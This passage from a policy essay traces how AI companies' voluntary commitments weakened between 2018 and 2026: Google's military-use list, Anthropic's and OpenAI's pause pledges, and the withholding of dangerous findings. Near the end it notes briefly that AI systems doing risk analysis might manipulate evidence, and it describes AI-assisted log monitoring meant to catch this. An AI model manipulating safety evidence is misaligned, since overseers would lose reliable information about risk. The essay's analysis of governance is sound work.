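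Google called its AI principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions. It listed four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In the same document, Google promised to continue working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. A later copy, Google's *AI Principles*, added that the list "may evolve" as the company gained experience.

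In February 2025, less than seven years after the pledge, Google replaced the principles with broad commitments to bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress, and dropped the list of excluded applications. In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, Google still promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. It also cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that companies in democracies should support national security.

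Five months later Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes agreements to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". The 2018 list would have allowed some of this work. For the rest, Google would have had to explain why a tool's main purpose was not to injure people. Once the list was gone, nobody could accuse Google of breaching it, so Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test cannot be applied.

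EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks. Staff protested again. A director resigned in June, and the headline of Collins (2026), *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, comes from the director's complaint. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a former researcher at the company's AI laboratory, describes a failed campaign against the deal. By his account, Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, insisted that the principles "haven't changed". This is defensible only if "the principles" means the general idea of weighing benefits against harms, because the specific rule that an employee could have pointed to is gone.

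### The promise to pause

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy's rising safety levels were modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. If a model was about to reach a level for which Anthropic had not yet prepared the safeguards, the company would stop training it, delay its release, or both. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic addressed to the British government, calls this perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

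The first version set out a procedure for keeping the promise. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. The tests were meant to raise an alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the alarm level at one test would therefore have at most four times that level at the next, or about two-thirds of the danger level. If the alarm sounded and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training while staff worked out whether the test had been too cautious.

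Anthropic also wrote that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not excuse such risks from its own. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would consult governments before invoking it. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Later versions loosened the policy's procedures before changing its promise. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed sixfold margin because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. It also extended the maximum interval between rounds of tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent testing over good testing. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its next security standard to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that so few employees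 could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. Eight days after the change, it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that requirements changed somewhat when they became inconvenient.

The promise changed in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations if its rivals do not. It still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

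| Situation when safeguards are inadequate | 2023 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| All close competitors can show strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | No commitment, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

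A company is most tempted to continue in the third situation. Even the first two commitments apply only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, which it admits it will often lack.

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The argument is reasonable if rivals would carry on regardless. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also believes that good practice spreads by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that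 those companies then become much more interested in it. If this works for pauses too, Anthropic gave up a chance to lead when it dropped its unconditional promise. Perhaps it works only for practices that require little sacrifice, and a company that paused for a long time could lose its position.

OpenAI made a similar change earlier. The first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 revision lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

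Both companies' new provisions for adjusting to competitors look like drift by the test in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. Some of Anthropic's other changes look like learning, such as its more exact description of what help with a novel biological weapon would meet its threshold. But Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise because of its competitors, whereas NIH relaxed its rules for *E. coli* K-12 because of evidence of safety.

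The 2026 policy is stricter in some other ways. Anthropic must now publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, show the unredacted versions to at least 200 employees, and pay for an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its own procedures. A trust that helps govern the company can demand an external review. The policy makes fewer commitments than before, but these duties make it easier to discover when Anthropic breaks one.

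On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next leading model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said he might delay it further if he was not satisfied by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The decision is evidence that a company can hold back a valuable product without an order from a regulator. But it affects general release, whereas the 2023 promise also covered training. Anthropic may also have sacrificed little, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news.

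### Withholding dangerous findings

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers at Brown University had built and released a model of similar size.

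OpenAI gave up little by waiting nine months, and the feared harm did not appear, so the episode is weak evidence that a developer would hold back when it had more to lose by waiting. Acting alone, OpenAI kept the technique out of other people's hands for about six months.

The latest example concerns knowledge instead of a product. On 5 December 2026 the two companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Their models had helped find weaknesses in cryptography, which the companies had reported to the US government and said posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The statement announced no pause in this research, although *The New York Times* had reported, according to Digg, that the National Security Agency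 wanted the companies to pause it and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

The idea that a developer should hold back a dangerous discovery until others can prepare has survived since 2019. The danger is more specific now, and two rivals acted together, but each case still depended on the companies' own judgement. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). Fear that others would publish first also helped to defeat Szilard's plan in 1939. That concern is a better argument against a long silence than against a short one, since even a few months may be enough to replace a vulnerable system.

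### Whether developers do what they promise

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models and protect them from theft, and other companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score 16 companies on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

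These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company with excellent security may keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves, and it would then score as badly as a company with no security. A company could also publish an impressive policy and ignore it, and its score would then be too high. The audit therefore mainly shows that outsiders could not confirm about half of what the companies had promised.

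The Future of Life Institute asks independent experts to grade companies using public documents and a questionnaire. In the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and a panel's grades depend heavily on its standards, but the results are broadly consistent with the audit's.

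Individual developers may not take much notice of codes either. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that each required an ethical decision. They told some participants to consider the ACM's code and used the others as a comparison group. The code made no observable difference to the decisions.

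The experiment suggests that newcomers will not adopt a norm merely because someone gives it to them in writing. It does not show that a code has no effect on people who have worked under it for ten years, because a single reading before a questionnaire is a poor imitation of professional training, and nobody's job depended on the answers. The *Handbook for the Physiological Laboratory* did not give its readers the rules, but the experiment suggests that including them might not have helped much.

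### Applying the eight predictors

The factors that went with survival in the earlier cases are mostly missing here.

| Predictor | Limits on military use | Promise to pause | Withholding findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory check | None; the main customer wants fewer limits | No approval needed before training or release | None |
| Rule defined by harm | Partly | Yes, but the company judges the harm | Yes, but the company judges the harm |
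| Countable limit | None | Largely abandoned in 2024 | None |
| Visible breaches | Sometimes, through leaks and lawsuits | Mostly through the company's own reports | Rarely |
| Low cost to developers | No | No | Often |
| Outside constituency | Campaigners and some staff | Campaigners, some staff and legislators | Security experts, though they disagree |
| Scheduled review | None | Frequent | None |
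| Accepted evidence of danger | The objection is mainly moral | Disputed | Strong for specific findings |

A mandatory check had the best record of the eight, and AI has only partial versions of one. Stanford's AI institute requires an ethics review from anyone who applies for its grants, which constrains academics but not companies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This makes it riskier for a company to break its promises, but the company can still weaken them, because it writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes its reasons. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would go further by creating a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, much as a review board must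 approve a covered experiment. None of the three had become law by early December.

The government can also use its power as a customer against a norm. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. A California court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

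Anthropic kept to its limits even though this put a large contract and its standing with the government at risk, which is better evidence of a working norm than any published principle. But the military still had other suppliers. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that in August officials added Grok and ChatGPT to the Pentagon's AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini. One company's observance therefore did little to widen the norm's coverage, as we would expect from Reich's objection.

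A rule defined by harm adapts well to new techniques, and the safety frameworks focus on what a model could help someone do rather than how it works. Their weakness is that the company that wants to release the model also judges its potential harm. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ideally decide whether a safety argument is adequate.

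AI developers have had difficulty finding limits that can be checked by counting. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if progress doubles in speed and AI doing the research is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold to meet the threshold. But staff must estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

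In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a simpler number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Under their plan, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, laboratories would agree on a series of perplexity limits and pass each one only with adequate safeguards. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could also keep a model's perplexity above the limit while improving the model through other kinds of training. HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers has a similar weakness. Perplexity could still be useful as a trigger for closer inspection, if nobody mistook it for a measure of danger.

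Breaches are hard for outsiders to detect. Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, had to sue for the military contracts, and many of the pages it received were heavily redacted. A training run that should have stopped leaves even less evidence outside the company. Anthropic's risk reports and anonymous complaint channels may help, and the company has promised not to use contracts to stop former staff from raising safety concerns.

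How much people must give up to follow a norm probably best explains which norms have weakened. Developers lose relatively little by withholding a finding for some months, and doing so seems to remain acceptable. A company that refuses military work or stops a training run can lose its place among the leaders, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their rules on these matters. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei and Altman have also asked for limits that would bind both their own companies and their rivals. The signatories and both executives seem to expect that developers will make a large sacrifice only if their competitors have to make it too.

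Employees are an unusual outside constituency because they depend on the companies they criticise. In 2018, enough Google staff resigned or threatened to resign that the company gave up a contract. The resignations of 2026 have had no comparable effect. Staff might have more influence if a legislature or regulator took up their demands, as Parliament took up the antivivisectionists'.

Frequent review has not protected the promise to pause. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Reviews can keep a rule up to date, but Anthropic controls this one and can also use reviews to tighten or relax it.

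The last predictor is agreement about danger, which AI developers have not reached. Mowshowitz notes that the safety framework did not produce a consensus on how risky particular models are, especially in biology. The biologists of 1974 had no proof of danger either, but they expected their pause to be short. AI developers who believe that later models pose the largest risks have no obvious date by which they could answer their questions and end a pause.

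### Where AI differs from the earlier cases

The most important difference between AI and biology is that the leading AI companies are privately funded, so no agency can influence them as strongly as NIH could influence biologists through its grants. The closest equivalent is government purchasing, which the Pentagon has used to demand fewer restrictions.

The small number of leading firms should make agreement easier. A dozen chief executives can meet in one room, and the two companies that published the cryptography statement could coordinate quickly. Concentration worries Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who has advised the European Union on AI. He argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that powerful companies can exploit a system in which many bodies claim authority and none can overrule the others. The number of firms may also be small only at the leading edge. A norm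 that all the leading firms observed would cover less of the field as soon as smaller developers could build models with the same dangerous abilities.

How useful the history of research ethics is as a guide depends on what kind of AI turns out to be dangerous. Vermeer suggests that if dangerous AI needs huge resources and physical equipment that officials can monitor, governments could borrow from the control of nuclear technology. If it is easy to obtain, a closer model is genetic engineering, which is governed by a mixture of scientific norms and local oversight. Research-ethics history is less useful in the first case, because governments could try to control the equipment directly.

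States also want AI much more than they wanted most of the techniques in the six cases. For example, no government was pressing scientists to grow embryos for longer than 14 days. Governments want military and economic advantages from AI, and Google cited the competition for them when it dropped its list. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. The fission physicists are the nearest precedent, and state demand strengthened their secrecy. But the government wanted to keep their research from an enemy, and it could do that while still doing as much of the research as possible.

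AI also changes faster than these earlier technologies. Floridi points out that governments took decades to build the system that restrains nuclear weapons, while the abilities of AI models change over months or years. British embryologists had more than 25 years between the 14-day law and the first experiments that tested it. An AI developer may write a rule for a future model and then build that model before anyone has worked out how to apply the rule. This is a reason to prefer rules that name a decision-maker over rules that try to foresee every technique.

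Finally, AI systems now do part of the work. Shame and reputation help to enforce professional norms, but it is unclear how far they apply to software. A model trained well to follow a rule might do so more reliably than a tired employee, but developers can also train another model to ignore the rule. Anthropic says in its policy that AI systems may do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. It therefore plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.

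Automation may also weaken employees' leverage. Google could not easily replace thousands of engineers in 2018. If AI systems take over more of the research, a company could lose its most principled staff and hardly slow down.

### Whether voluntary norms lead to law or displace it

Floridi distinguishes two kinds of non-binding rule. One prepares the way for law, as decades of voluntary data-protection guidelines did for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The other substitutes for law, because each new declaration gives the public a false sense of protection and reduces the pressure for real enforcement. He thinks most international declarations on AI belong to the second kind.

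Floridi offers four signs that a rule is heading towards law: a date for review or expiry, an explicit plan and timetable for a binding version, duties for named actors, and some monitoring or reporting. A declaration with none of these is almost certainly a substitute for law. He designed the signs for international agreements, but they also help in assessing company policies. Google's 2018 list had none of them. Anthropic's current policy has regular reviews, a named official and public reports. It also recommends outside governance of all leading developers, though without a timetable.

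Some evidence suggests that the safety frameworks have already helped to produce law. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and says that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act then put the idea of a framework into law. Similarly, much of the 1876 Act came from British physiologists' rules of 1871. Legislators can act faster if companies have already tried a procedure and learned which parts work.

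However, recombinant DNA is also a warning, because NIH's guidelines probably made it easier for Congress to let federal bills regulating the research lapse in the late 1970s. *Getting democracy wrong* (2024) compares that history with the Asilomar AI Principles and argues that such principles set the agenda, restrict public involvement and strengthen industry's control over how society governs AI.

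By late 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for binding limits, so the simple criticism that companies write principles to avoid regulation does not fit them well. Amodei's outline for a law includes risk assessments, outside tests and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI can help to build stronger AI. A subtler criticism still applies, which is that companies can shape a law in their own favour by writing the first draft. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks may have his own reasons for opposing regulation, but the concern has a precedent, since British scientists gained control of the licensing system within seven years of the 1876 Act.

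Much therefore depends on who appoints the checkers. Anthropic's policy is to select the external reviewers of its risk reports itself, subject to its trust's approval, and to exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.
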